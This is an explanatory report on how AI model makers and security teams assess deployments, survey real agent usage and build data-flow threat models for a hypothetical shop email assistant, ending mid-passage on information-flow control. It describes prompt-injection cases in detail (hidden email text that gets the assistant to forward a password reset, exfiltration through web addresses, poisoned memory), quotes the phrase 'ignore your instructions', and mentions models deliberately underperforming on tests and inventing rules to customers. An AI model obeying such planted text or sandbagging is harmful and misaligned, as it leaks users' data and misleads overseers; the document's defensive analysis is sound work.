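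Companies can also repeat the test. The Code requires them to state in advance the foreseeable conditions under which their safety case would no longer hold. They must update their report when they have reasonable grounds to think that something has seriously undermined it, such as new tools, more computing power at run time or a major change in how customers integrate the model. They generally update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months. A company that makes the change itself must finish the new assessment before release. In 2023, Sharkey and colleagues similarly proposed audits for any planned change in a system's affordances.

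Retesting works best when the maker learns of the new setup and can still respond. The Code suggests that companies monitor public forums and software repositories, which might reveal a popular new harness but not one that a criminal group keeps to itself. A company that runs a model on its own servers can restrict access after a worrying result. OpenAI would not have that option with gpt-oss, so it had to allow for future improvements before release.

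### Behavior in weaker deployments

Even a perfect test setup would establish an upper bound only for capabilities, because propensities don't necessarily increase with affordances. Suppose the maker tests whether its model lies to customers, using an assistant with full power to pay refunds. The assistant pays what the shop owes and never lies. The web shop then removes the refund function, and in this weaker deployment the assistant can't satisfy an angry shopper, so it lies by inventing a rule about opened packaging.

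The same problem applies to testing reliability, and the Code lists a lack of reliability among the propensities. Testing with a harness that has a good memory could miss a mistake that appears in a cheaper one, where the assistant forgets that it has already paid a refund and pays it again. The upper-bound argument works for harms that require the model to succeed at something difficult, but many of the web shop's likely losses would come from the model failing at easy tasks.

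Propensities can also distort tests of capability. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a definition under which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". A model that recognizes a test and deliberately does badly may therefore score low despite having a dangerous capability. Fine-tuning that rewards success might make deliberate failure harder, but it can also remove the propensities the developer wants to measure. Tests of OpenAI's fine-tuned gpt-oss, for example, could not measure how often the released version would refuse.

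The usual reply is to test propensities in many contexts. The Code calls for open-ended testing that looks for unexpected behavior, and suggests that makers document how varied their test environments are and how those environments differ from real conditions. Sharkey and colleagues expected testing propensities to be much harder than testing capabilities, because testers would have to cover every setting, or at least a representative sample. They hoped researchers could eventually predict behavior in untested settings from a model's internal workings, but considered the methods of 2023 inadequate.

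Testing every combination of five kinds of user, ten sets of tools and twenty tasks would require 1,000 settings. To have a 95% chance of seeing a behavior that occurs once in a thousand conversations, testers would need about 3,000 conversations in each setting, or three million in total. A large company could automate that many, but it would learn little about the web shop if none of the settings resembled a refund assistant. It also can't choose a representative sample without knowing which deployments exist.

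## Describing deployments from usage data and typical architectures

A maker can't list its model's deployments before release, but a few months later many of them exist. Researchers can then estimate how common different setups are, and sort them into a few types, using requests to the maker's servers, companies' product advertisements, and the published tools that programmers connect to models. The maker can use these deployments as a rough guide to those of its next model.

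*Ecosystem Graphs* (Bommasani, Soylu and colleagues, 2023) is an early map of this kind. By March 2023 it covered 64 datasets, 128 models and 70 applications from 63 organizations, with 356 dependencies between them, such as the reliance of Microsoft's search engine Bing on GPT-4. A reader could use the map to see which products a faulty model might affect. But its arrows show only that one thing depends on another, so a security engineer couldn't learn from it what data Bing sent to GPT-4 or what GPT-4 could do there.

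### Grouping conversations by topic

The company that runs a model has much richer data, but it can't reasonably have its staff read millions of private conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a language model do the reading:

1. The model summarizes each conversation, for instance by stating what task the user wanted done, and leaves out private details.
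2. Software groups summaries with similar meanings into clusters.
3. The model reads samples from each cluster and writes a title and description.
4. Software and the model arrange the clusters into a hierarchy, from broad categories such as writing help to much narrower ones.

Clio drops any cluster with too few conversations or accounts, because its description might identify someone. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of attacks on Clio, gives a minimum of 50 chats as an example.

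Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations with known topics, and it assigned 94% to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. They then ran it on a million real conversations from Anthropic's chat site. The largest category, web and mobile app development, made up just over 10% of them.

This lets analysts find uses that nobody thought to look for, which is hard to do with risk scenarios. In one cluster, many accounts were asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the accounts were working together, and the company removed them. Anthropic doesn't apply the minimum cluster size in safety investigations like this one, so its staff can see rarer patterns than it publishes.

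The published results exclude business customers, including every company that uses Claude through the API, the interface that lets its programs send requests to the model. They would therefore omit the web shop's refund assistant. Even for the conversations Clio covers, a topic such as "customer refunds" doesn't show whether the model can issue refunds.

### Measuring what agents do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) includes API customers. The researchers sampled 998,481 tool calls, which are requests from a model for its harness to carry out an action. Claude classified each call using the instructions and conversation that led up to it. Nearly half the calls were for software engineering. About 80% came from agents that seemed to have some safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% seemed to have a person involved. About 8,000 calls (0.8%) were for actions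 that looked irreversible, such as emailing a customer.

These percentages are rough. The researchers checked Claude's classifications and found that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. It could also miss a person who reviews the agent's work later, in the customer's own software. The researchers also couldn't tell whether an agent's financial trades were real or simulated.

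A bigger problem for drawing a diagram is that Anthropic cannot reliably link separate API requests into one session. Each published cluster describes one kind of action, such as retrieving patients' medical records or sending meeting reminders. The clusters show that agents do both, but not how often the same agent does both. Such combinations can be risky, as with the two tools that together could leak customer records.

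Anthropic can follow whole sessions in its own programming agent, Claude Code. The median turn, measured from when Claude starts working to when it stops, took only about 45 seconds. But about one turn in a thousand lasted longer than 25 minutes in late September 2025, and by early January 2026 the same share lasted longer than 45 minutes. New users let the agent act without any manual approval about 20% of the time, while people who had used it for 750 sessions did so more than 40% of the time. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, so they hadn't stopped paying attention.

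By default, users of Claude Code must approve each action, so a data-flow diagram based on the default settings would include an approval step. In many deployments, the user has switched that step off. Two customers with identical software can therefore need different diagrams, and the maker can find this out only by looking at how people use it.

### Counting tools and products

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) starts from the tools instead. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic released in November 2024. An MCP server is a small program that offers an agent one or more tools, such as tools for reading a calendar and adding appointments. Stein, who works at the UK AI Security Institute, collected 19,388 public servers with 177,436 tools, all created between November 2024 and February 2026.

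He separated tools that read data or help with reasoning from "action" tools, which change something outside the model. Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads over those 16 months. The number of servers that can make payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. General-purpose tools, such as those that control a web browser, rose from 41% to 50% of downloads.

In a data-flow diagram, a tool that sends money through one payment company connects to a single external entity, which a team can name and ask about. A browser can connect to any website, so the team can only label the entity "the web". By this measure, about half of downloads now go to open-ended tools like the browser.

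Downloads are an imperfect measure of use. Stein had download figures for only 3,854 of the servers, and these figures count installations rather than tool calls. His method also credits each installation to every tool on the server, so a server that can both read and delete files adds to the total for action tools even if the agent using it only reads them. The data also exclude private tools. The web shop's refund function would probably be missing, since a shop has no reason to publish a program written for its own order database.

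*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers finished products, with 45 pieces of information on each of 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025, gathered from public sources and correspondence with the developers. Twelve were chat applications, five worked mainly through a browser or a device's screen, and thirteen automated tasks for businesses. Nearly all of them ran on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, and 20 supported MCP, so an assessor who understands a few model families and one tool standard knows much of what these products have in common.

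Information about the protections around the models is harder to find. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries on safety. Only nine products had documentation about isolating the agent from other systems. Other products may isolate their agents without documenting it, but an outsider couldn't confidently draw those boundaries on a diagram.

### Five types of deployment

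An assessor can sort most deployments into five types by which parts are fixed and who knows the rest. The types overlap, because an agent with tools may also be part of a chat service or another company's product.

| Deployment | Fixed elements and boundaries | What varies | Who could draw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted chat | The maker's model, harness and servers; the boundary between the user and the service | Accounts that users connect; what they do with the answers | The maker |
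| API behind another company's product | The model; the boundary where requests reach the maker | Databases, permissions, users, human review | The company that built the product |
| Agent with tools on a user's computer | The harness as shipped; its default permissions | Installed tools, files within reach, approval settings | The user or employer, if they know what is installed |
| The maker's internal use | The maker's own network and access rules | Staff projects, tools and permissions | The maker, even before release |
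| Downloaded weights | The published file | Everything else, including further training | Whoever runs the model |

Hosted chat is the easiest deployment for the maker to draw, although it may need several diagrams. Staufer and colleagues point out that the same chat window can be used to answer questions and to take actions on websites, and that users may not expect a request to have real consequences.

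With an API, each company knows only part of the system. The web shop knows its refund limit, and the model's maker knows how it stores requests. Sometimes a third company is involved. HubSpot, which makes business software, lets its customers build agents that run on OpenAI's models. HubSpot can't foresee every use, and the customers can't inspect the model, so a complete diagram would need information from all three companies. An outsider with access to the harness, the code that runs the agent, could still learn a good deal. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Stein, Cihon and colleagues propose scoring an agent's impact and human oversight from this code, without running the agent.

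An agent on an employee's computer may have wide access that nobody planned. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), which is about finding agents that a company hasn't approved, cites documentation that a local MCP server runs with the permissions of the user's account. If the employee can open the payroll files, the server may be able to as well. The employer can't diagram this deployment until it finds the agent, though configuration files can reveal an agent even when it isn't running.

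The maker's internal use is the only one of the five that normally exists before release, so the maker could diagram it while still deciding whether to release the model. Internal use is also heavy. According to *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), a study of OpenAI's agent Codex, nearly everyone at OpenAI uses it. At Anthropic, staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per Claude Code session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, so a diagram that shows human intervention as a safeguard against mistakes would need regular revision. Outsiders know little about these internal systems, which the AI Agent Index excludes.

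When people run downloaded weights, the model's maker receives no requests and so has no usage data. It also can't assume the model will stay fixed, because users can fine-tune it. This is why OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss itself before publishing it.

### A product with known parts

When a maker sells a complete agent, it can assess that agent instead of a typical one. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), a safety document, lists the agent's main parts: a remote browser, a command-line terminal with limited network access, and connectors to outside services such as Google Drive. The agent works on a virtual computer that OpenAI hosts, and Staufer and colleagues report that it needs the user's approval for sensitive steps such as paying at a checkout.

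With this list, a reviewer can trace how an attack might move through the product. Suppose an attacker hides an instruction on a web page for the agent to copy a document from the user's Google Drive into a form on the attacker's site. If the model obeys, this is a prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions from someone with no authority to give them. The page comes in through the browser, the document comes in through the connector, and the document leaves through the browser. A test of the model alone would include neither the document nor a way to send it.

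The parts also suggest where to look for protection. Limits on the terminal's network access may block one way for data to leave, but the browser needs the web to be useful. The AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry lists training against prompt injection among the safeguards and notes that OpenAI launched the agent with its memory disabled. In a diagram, memory would be a data store, and disabling it removes the path by which an instruction planted in one session could reach a later one.

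Even here, business users can change the architecture by building their own connectors through MCP. A company that connects its payroll system creates a deployment with data and permissions that OpenAI couldn't have examined in advance. Most products offer less information to start from. Staufer and colleagues found agent-specific system cards for only four of the 30 products.

### What a random sample can miss

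Suppose researchers somehow obtain a list of a million deployments and pick 3,000 at random. In none of them does the model have access to both payroll records and an unrestricted browser. If a share p of all deployments has this architecture, the chance that the sample contains none is

(1 − p)^3000

As with the 3,000 test conversations for a rare behavior, this chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.001. At 95% confidence, the architecture could still exist in about 1,000 of the million deployments. To rule out more than ten, the researchers would have to examine about 259,000. To have a 95% chance of including one unique deployment, they would have to examine 950,000.

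Real samples are further from this ideal because nobody has the list. Anthropic sampled tool calls, and it acknowledges that this overrepresents deployments that make many calls. If the 1,000 payroll deployments each made 10 calls a day and the other 999,000 each made 1,000, the payroll deployments would account for about 0.001% of all calls, and a sample the size of Anthropic's would contain about ten payroll calls. If those ten formed their own cluster and the minimum cluster size were 50, the results would omit it.

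A larger sample from the same source wouldn't cover deployments outside it. Anthropic later studied about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, but those sessions can't show what people do with model weights they download.

The population also changes quickly. The number of active Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, so even a complete survey of users in January would have missed at least four in five of those active at the end of June.

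Researchers can improve their chances by searching where they expect trouble. When Anthropic released a model that could operate a computer in October 2024, Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on conversations in which Claude used that ability, because the company didn't think it could anticipate every risk. This works for rare uses of a feature the company already knows about, but it helps less with a combination nobody has thought to search for.

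### When the rare deployment matters

Typical deployments are a good enough guide when harm accumulates from many small failures. A maker that wants to reduce ordinary mistakes can reasonably test software engineering agents first, since they make so many of the calls. Overlooking 0.1% of deployments will barely change the total, as long as those deployments are about as risky as the rest.

The deployments that a survey misses may be much riskier than the ones it describes. In an invented example, mistakes cost each of the 999,000 ordinary deployments $100 a year on average, or about $100 million in total. Each of the 1,000 unseen deployments has a 1% chance per year of causing $10 million in damage, so their expected cost is also $100 million. A survey that describes 99.9% of deployments correctly would then miss about half of the expected harm.

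Deliberate misuse is even harder to judge from past frequency, because attackers choose their own setups. For such cases, the maker still needs to test the model under the strongest plausible deployment, and usage data can help it decide what is plausible. Stein's collection includes an unofficial Google Calendar MCP server published in December 2024. Anthropic added a ready-made calendar tool to its chat service the following April, and OpenAI did so in August. A tester who followed the public repositories could have included a calendar tool in tests months before most users had one.

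## Drawing the diagram for one deployment

A security team can draw a diagram of a particular deployment once somebody decides what the model will read and what it may do. Suppose the web shop gives its office manager an email assistant. It reads her mail, opens web pages, sends messages, and remembers her preferences from one day to the next. The shop runs a downloaded model on its own server, so the shop's developers know all the parts.

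### Ten flows and sixty questions

The diagram has three processes: the model, the harness and a tool runner. The tool runner carries out the model's requests in place of the harness and also receives new mail. The two data stores are the mailbox and the assistant's memory. The external entities are the manager, websites and outside senders, who also receive mail from her.

| Flow | Route | What it carries |
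|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Manager ↔ harness | Her requests and the assistant's answers |
| Context | Harness → model | The shop's instructions, the conversation, and any mail, web pages or memories |
| Model output | Model → harness | Answers and requests to use tools |
| Tool exchange | Harness ↔ tool runner | Requests and their results |
| Mailbox access | Tool runner ↔ mailbox | Stored messages |
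| Memory access | Harness ↔ memory | Notes from earlier sessions |
| Incoming mail | Outside senders → tool runner | New messages |
| Outgoing mail | Tool runner → outside senders | Replies, new messages and forwarded ones |
| Web request | Tool runner → websites | The address of a page |
| Web page | Websites → tool runner | The page itself |

The formula gives 18 + 6 + 30 + 6 = 60 questions. Four of the arrows point both ways to keep the drawing small. If the developers drew each direction separately, they would have 14 flows and 72 questions.

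They mark three trust boundaries. The first is between the manager and the harness, where she logs in. The second separates the tool runner from outside senders and websites. The third surrounds the model, even though it runs on the shop's own server. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, recommends a boundary there because a language model is, in classical security terms, an "untrusted code generator", whose output needs checking before any program acts on it. Seven flows cross a boundary, while the tool exchange, mailbox access and memory access stay inside the shop's own software.

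The developers also have to decide what kind of element the model is. Nagaraja and Bahsi, in *Cyber Threat Modeling of an LLM-Based Healthcare System*, considered drawing theirs as a data store, but drew it as a process because a data store would have left out spoofing and elevation of privilege. If they had rented the model over the internet, they would have drawn it as an external entity. Drawing the model that way in the shop's diagram would cut the questions about it from six to two and the total to 56. The question about elevation of privilege would disappear, although a rented model could send the same mail. A team that rents its model should therefore still ask all six questions.

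### How a stranger's message becomes an instruction

Suppose a stranger emails the manager an ordinary-looking inquiry. At the bottom, in white text on a white background, he tells her assistant to find the latest password reset message and forward it to him. The manager asks for a summary of her unread mail. The harness fetches the messages and passes them to the model, the model requests that the reset message be forwarded, and the tool runner sends it.

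The answers to the standard questions about incoming mail are all normal here. Nobody altered, read or blocked the message in transit, and the stranger used his own name.

The attack succeeds in the next step, when the context is assembled. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* explains that traditional software treats untrusted input as data, while an AI system receives conversation and instructions in a single stream. The model receives the shop's rules, the manager's request and the stranger's message as one long text. The harness can label the message as only an email, but the label is also text, and the model may not act on it. Microsoft therefore wants teams to treat the step that assembles this text as a security boundary.

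The web shop's developers know a version of this problem, SQL injection, which programmers can prevent by sending the command and the shopper's text to the database separately. A language model has no separate input for text that it must never obey. Shostack (2026) therefore calls prompt injection "currently unsolvable" in *PHANTOM-B*, a paper on threats to software that uses language models.

The hostile text doesn't have to look like a command either. In one of Shostack's examples, an employee's expense claim includes a story about a grandmother who found it better to approve such expenses than to argue about them. If a model processes the claim with no other controls, he expects it to approve an expensive hotel. A filter that searches for phrases such as "ignore your instructions" would not catch the story.

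The model's output also looks normal because it is a correctly formed request to forward a message. The manager forwards messages every day, and the tool runner has permission to do it. *TRACE* (2026), which compares threat modeling methods, criticizes the STRIDE categories for leaving out whether an action was authorized. Developers can still find this attack under elevation of privilege if they ask whether a stranger could use the manager's rights through the model. But they are unlikely to ask that unless they already know that the text of an email can steer a model.

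Data can leave the shop through outgoing mail or a web request. The web request is easier to overlook because opening a page seems like reading, but the address sent out can contain stolen text. *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (nccdavid, 2024), written for the security company NCC Group, describes an attack on Google's Bard in which a malicious document contained instructions for the model to load an image from an attacker's site, with the chat history added to the image's address. Willison, a programmer who has collected many such cases on his blog, describes a later demonstration against Google's programming tool Antigravity. Instructions in tiny type on a web page got the model to gather passwords and code from the user's files and send them out through a browser.

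### Flows that the model chooses

A programmer decided when the web shop's checkout would send a charge request to the payment company, so the developers could draw that flow before anyone used the shop. In the email assistant, the model chooses its tools as it works. The arrows from the tool runner show where data can go, but no programmer has decided which data will go there.

The assistant can draw on four sources: the conversation, the mailbox, the memory and web pages. It has three tools that act on the outside world: one sends new messages, one forwards existing messages and one opens web addresses. Any source can influence any tool, so there are 4 × 3 = 12 possible paths. When the manager asks for a summary of her mail, she intends none of these paths. When she asks the assistant to answer a customer's question about a delivery, she intends the paths from the conversation and the mailbox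 to a new message. The developers need to review all 12 paths, including those that no ordinary request would use. If they add a calendar that the assistant can read and send invitations from, there will be 5 × 4 = 20 paths.

Even this count leaves out some combinations. In a theft, the attacker's instruction may come from one source and the private data from another. A stranger can plant text in the mailbox or on a web page, or in the memory if the assistant takes notes on what it reads. Private data can come from the mailbox, the memory or the conversation. Three tools can carry the data out, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 routes for a theft. A team could review them one by one, but they all depend on the same few conditions.

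### Rules for dangerous combinations

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three conditions that together let an attacker steal data:

- the agent can access private data
- the agent reads content that an attacker could have written
- the agent can communicate with the outside in a way that could carry the data

The email assistant meets all three conditions. The mailbox alone accounts for the first two, since it holds private messages and accepts mail from anyone. A developer can check the conditions in a minute, without working through the 27 routes. Removing any one of them blocks this kind of theft but makes the assistant much less useful, because it would have to ignore the manager's private mail, ignore mail from strangers, or never send anything.

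Meta's Rule of Two, from October 2025, turns a similar list into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of three properties: it handles untrustworthy input, it can reach sensitive systems or private data, and it can change something or communicate externally. If it needs all three, a person should supervise it. The third property is broader than Willison's, which covers only external communication. An email that gets the assistant to delete unpaid invoices falls outside the trifecta because no data is stolen, but the Rule of Two covers it.

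Neither rule guarantees safety when only two conditions hold. An assistant with no private data could still send insulting replies to customers in the manager's name. Memory can also undermine a limit that applies to one session, since the assistant may save a note about a stranger's message on Monday and read it again on Friday, when no new mail has arrived. The developers should count the memory as untrustworthy input if anything from outside can get into it.

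Software can search for these combinations. Toxic flow analysis, a method from the security company Invariant Labs, builds a graph of an agent's tools, labels each tool by what it reads and what it can do, and looks for dangerous sequences. Dehghantanha proposes a similar graph in which each arrow is labeled with the attacker's technique and the conditions it requires. One path leads from a web page to the model, then to a harmful tool command, and finally to a changed file. The graph also marks where a defense could break the path. Unlike an ordinary data-flow diagram, these graphs show which flows an attacker could trigger by controlling another flow.

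### Flows inside a trust boundary

If the developers spend most of their time on flows that cross a boundary, they will look least at the tool exchange, mailbox access and memory access. Hernan and colleagues thought such inner flows deserved some attention, but in their healthcare study Nagaraja and Bahsi generally left components inside a boundary out of the direct analysis. The system they studied answers questions from patients and doctors using medical records, outside sources of knowledge and a language model. Its diagram has five external entities, 33 flows, seven processes, four data stores and eight trust boundaries, so the formula gives 163 questions. In their 2026 follow-up on the same system, *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems*, Nagaraja and Bahsi assumed that flows inside a boundary were "secure due to mutual trust".

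This assumption can fail for the email assistant. Suppose that on Monday a stranger sends a message claiming that a supplier has a new bank account, and the assistant saves this as a note. On Friday, the manager asks it to prepare a payment to the supplier. The harness reads the note, and the payment goes to the stranger's account. The false information crossed the outer boundary on Monday, but the harness received it on Friday from one of the shop's own data stores, through a flow that no outsider could reach.

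Assuming mutual trust is reasonable when the threat is eavesdropping, since a stranger can't listen to traffic inside the shop's server. But that assumption doesn't cover where the contents of the traffic came from. To catch the false account number, the developers have to follow the text from its origin, which is the idea behind information-flow control.

The healthcare study partly addresses this problem. In its diagram, text from outside crosses one boundary on arrival and another on its way to the model. Nagaraja and Bahsi also found that an attacker might insert misleading information into a data store inside a boundary. The follow-up connects such findings in attack trees, which show the combinations of steps that lead to an attacker's goal. One path runs from a hidden instruction in an outside knowledge base to a recommendation for a drug that the patient shouldn't take. The attack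 trees therefore cover part of what the assumption about inner flows leaves out.

### Treating the model as an attacker

It is hard to establish whether a model will resist every hostile message, so nccdavid suggests designing the system as if it won't. He treats the model as a potential threat actor, meaning someone who might attack the system, and would deny it anything an attacker shouldn't have. For the email assistant, the developers would ask what happens if the model requests the worst action its tools allow, instead of how likely it is to obey a stranger.

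This approach also covers failures that don't involve an attacker. nccdavid describes a factory where a model decides when conditions are dangerous enough to stop production. The model might fail to stop the machines because it misjudges the situation. The engineers can keep the model but add a separate check for conditions they already know are dangerous.

Taken literally, his advice would rule out the email assistant. He writes that a model that accepts arbitrary input shouldn't have access to anything an attacker shouldn't reach, but this assistant has to read both strangers' messages and the manager's private mail. He acknowledges that the safest design, in which a model only receives text and returns a response, has limited use. The approach therefore works better for assessing how much damage the assistant could do than for deciding whether to build it.

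### Do these methods find more threats?

Security practitioners began drawing diagrams of language model applications soon after companies started building them. AI Village, a community of hackers and data scientists, published a data-flow diagram with trust boundaries in 2023. Since then, people have proposed new methods faster than they have tested them.

One of the few tests used a real system much like the shop's assistant. In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) worked with a small company whose software reads customers' emails and writes market reports. They applied three published methods to the software's diagram, focusing on the processes that involve a language model. They then compared the results with the security organization OWASP's list of ten common risks, nine of which applied to this system.

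| Method | Kind of diagram | Risks found, out of nine | Prompt injection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-as-a-Service framework, based on STRIDE | Ordinary data-flow diagram | 3 | Missed |
| ADMIn, based on attacks on data, models and inputs | Ordinary data-flow diagram | 4 | Found |
| ThreatFinderAI, with its own software | Diagram with extra symbols for AI parts | 4 | Found |

None of the methods found excessive agency, in which a model has more power to act than it should. They also missed risks from outside suppliers, unsafe handling of the model's output, leaks of its instructions, and misinformation. Excessive agency is a serious omission for an email assistant, because its power to forward mail makes the stranger's message dangerous.

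The test involved only one system, and the researchers had to judge which findings matched which risks. They also didn't compare the methods with the work of a team that had no diagram, so the results can't show whether drawing one helps. Seven of the company's staff reviewed a report on the results, and one said the team wouldn't have noticed on its own that data could leak through cloud services. That is encouraging, but he was comparing the report with his own impression of what the team knew.

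*Beyond the Mandate* (2026) tests STRIDE on a larger list of threats. It lists 48 threats to a payment protocol for AI agents that shop on people's behalf, across five ways of arranging the agents and their tools. The arrangement matters because a hacked tool server may affect only the buyer's agent, or both the buyer's and the seller's if they share it. The researchers gave written descriptions of the five arrangements to STRIDE-GPT, a program that uses a language model to list STRIDE threats. It found 19 of the 48 threats fully, found 13 partly and missed 16. Two outside experts eventually agreed that all 16 were valid and different from the threats STRIDE-GPT had found.

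STRIDE-GPT did best on threats to authority, missing one of nine, and missed four of seven threats to accountability, such as records that don't show who was responsible for a transaction. It produced 124 entries, none of which added a threat to the researchers' list. The researchers ran it only once for each arrangement and had compiled the list themselves, so nobody knows how many threats both they and the tool missed. Human analysts with a diagram might do better or worse than a language model with a written description.

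The evidence in *ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) is weaker. The paper adds an "A" to STRIDE for attacks specific to AI agents, such as prompt injection and unsafe use of tools. Several models, trained on about 1,200 computer-generated examples, analyze a picture of a system, and another model combines their answers. In one example, a model found only prompt injection before this training, but afterwards it also found unsafe use of tools and hostile text in the agent's context.

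Bandara and colleagues claim that ASTRIDE significantly improves accuracy, but report neither an accuracy rate nor a comparison with human analysts. They also note signs of overfitting, in which a model does better on its training examples than on new ones. *Beyond the Mandate* considered using ASTRIDE but found no public materials for reproducing its analysis.

### Whether the notation has to change

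Shostack writes that data-flow diagrams "don't even require extension" to cover language models and the servers that offer them tools. Microsoft writes that AI systems break many of the assumptions behind traditional threat modeling. These positions mostly concern different parts of the four-question framework, so they conflict less than they seem to.

Shostack is talking about the first question, "What are we working on?" The email assistant's diagram supports his view, since it needed only the usual four kinds of element and some trust boundaries. *ThreMoLIA* (2025), a proposed tool for applications with language models, likewise accepts only data-flow diagrams as pictures of the system. Microsoft's complaints are mainly about what can go wrong and what to do about it. The same input can produce different outputs, models tend to follow instructions wherever they come from, and tools and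 memory let a failure spread.

Shostack agrees that the second question needs new prompts, because STRIDE may miss threats specific to language models. For the AI parts of a system, he proposes PHANTOM-B, which stands for prompt injection, hallucination, anthropomorphization (treating the model as a person), non-explainability, training issues, over-reliance, missing security engineering and biases. He would still apply STRIDE to the whole system. He presents no test of the list and suggests that teams try it themselves.

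The small company's results fit his view that the questions matter more than the symbols. Of the two methods that used ordinary diagrams, the one that included prompt injection in its list of attacks found it. The method with extra symbols found the same four kinds of risk as that one. A single case can't settle the matter, especially since four of the eight methods that Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues reviewed add AI parts to the diagram.

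Microsoft wants the first answer to also describe how the system assembles prompts, what it remembers, which tools it can use and where a person must approve an action. The shop's developers could draw all of this with ordinary symbols by splitting the harness into smaller processes. They would have more trouble showing that an email can change from data into an instruction when it enters the context. Sion and colleagues had already found this weakness in diagrams of ordinary software, and language models made it more serious.

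Microsoft also overstates one contrast. It says that traditional threat modeling assumes teams can eliminate risks completely, whereas teams working on AI have to limit the damage. But its own earlier guidance included accepting a risk as a possible response. A more convincing difference is how reliable the defenses are. A programmer can test whether the web shop takes prices from its own database, and the result should be the same tomorrow, but an assistant that ignores a hostile email in 99 tests may obey it in the hundredth.

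### Which of the assistant's harms appear in the diagram

The developers can now compare the diagram with the ways the email assistant might do harm.

| Harm | What the diagram shows |
|---|---|
| A stranger obtains private mail | The full path, from incoming mail through the model to outgoing mail or a web request |
| The assistant sends a message that nobody wanted | The path from the model's output to outgoing mail |
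| The manager asks for help with a fraud | The same path as for ordinary work |
| The manager believes wrong advice | The answer reaching her, but not what she does with it |
| The same weakness affects many companies | One company's assistant |

The diagram is most useful for leaked mail and unauthorized messages. It shows where the stranger's text comes in, which data it could reach and how that data could leave. The developers could add a control at each of these points.

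Fraud by the manager looks like normal use, as the phishing email did. Asking about repudiation may lead the developers to record who requested a fake invoice. That record could help a later investigation, but it wouldn't stop the invoice.

Whether a team identifies the risk of wrong advice depends partly on the questions it asks. Suppose the assistant misreads a contract and tells the manager that she can cancel it for free. Nobody attacked the system, so STRIDE has no obvious place for this harm. Shostack's list includes hallucination and over-reliance, and a team could ask about both at the conversation flow. The team could then have the assistant show the relevant clause next to its answer. The diagram still wouldn't show whether the manager reads the clause. Nagaraja and Bahsi avoided this problem in the healthcare system by assuming that the model's outputs were trustworthy, which is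 a large assumption when the output may be medical advice.

Effects across many deployments depend on facts outside the shop. Microsoft points out that a failure that occurs once in a million interactions may happen thousands of times a day in a worldwide service. If the manager makes 50 requests a day, the shop would see such a failure about once in 55 years, so its developers might reasonably ignore it, but the model's maker couldn't.

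Assistants may also infect one another. Suppose a hostile message instructs each assistant that receives it to forward it to five others, and 30% comply. Each infected assistant then infects 1.5 more on average, so one infection leads to about 58 new ones in the tenth round. If each infected assistant forwards the message to only three others, the average is 0.9 and the outbreak dies out. The shop's diagram shows how such a message could enter and leave. Its spread would depend on how many of the manager's contacts use similar assistants, and on what their companies allow those assistants to send.

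## Trust boundaries enforced outside the model

By Shostack's definition, a trust boundary exists only where some control separates the two sides. The email assistant's diagram has a dotted line between the tool runner and outside senders, but no control enforces it, so a stranger was able to get a password reset message. The web shop's developers still have to build that control.

The developers might begin by telling the model to ignore any instructions it finds in email. This takes almost no effort and probably helps, but it relies on the model to resist the stranger who is trying to steer it.

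### Why an instruction to the model is not a boundary

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C doubts that prompt injection will become as rare as SQL injection now is on websites. Both attacks get a system to treat data as an instruction, but programmers have a reliable fix for SQL injection. That attack dates from the 1990s and peaked around 2010, and it declined after a decade of data leaks led programmers to adopt safer methods. A language model only predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text so far, and nothing in that process separates instructions from data. Developers can mark an email as data or train the model to put their own instructions first, which makes attacks harder but doesn't rule them out.

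He therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using privileges the attacker lacks. Developers can usually fix this flaw in a program, but he argues that they can't fix it in a language model and should limit what the model can do. Like nccdavid, he advises them to assume that an attacker can use every tool the model can call.

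One simple rule he recommends is to reduce a model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. While the assistant reads a stranger's message, it could do only what the shop would let a stranger do. If the remaining risk is too high, he thinks a language model may be the wrong choice for the job.

### Labels that travel with the data

To apply that rule, the harness has to know where each piece of text came from. Information-flow control keeps track of this. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* divides the method into three steps:

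1. The software labels each piece of data by integrity (whether its source is trusted) and confidentiality (who may read it).
2. When the agent derives something new from the data, the software carries the labels over to the result.
3. Before each tool call, an ordinary program called a policy engine compares the labels with a rule. It then allows the call, blocks it or asks a person.

When a model combines several inputs, the software assumes that any of them may have influenced the output. The output is trusted only if every input is. If R₁ to Rₙ are the sets of people who may read the inputs, the set who may read the output is

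R = R₁ ∩ R₂ ∩ … ∩ Rₙ

A summary of two messages is therefore open only to people who could read both.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives two basic rules for checking an agent's actions. The trust rule allows an action with consequences, such as sending mail, only if the request and its contents come from trusted sources. The reader rule allows information to leave only if every recipient is permitted to read it.

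Suppose the manager asks for a summary of her unread mail, which includes the stranger's message with its hidden instruction. The harness updates the labels on the model's context, which is all the text the model has received so far.

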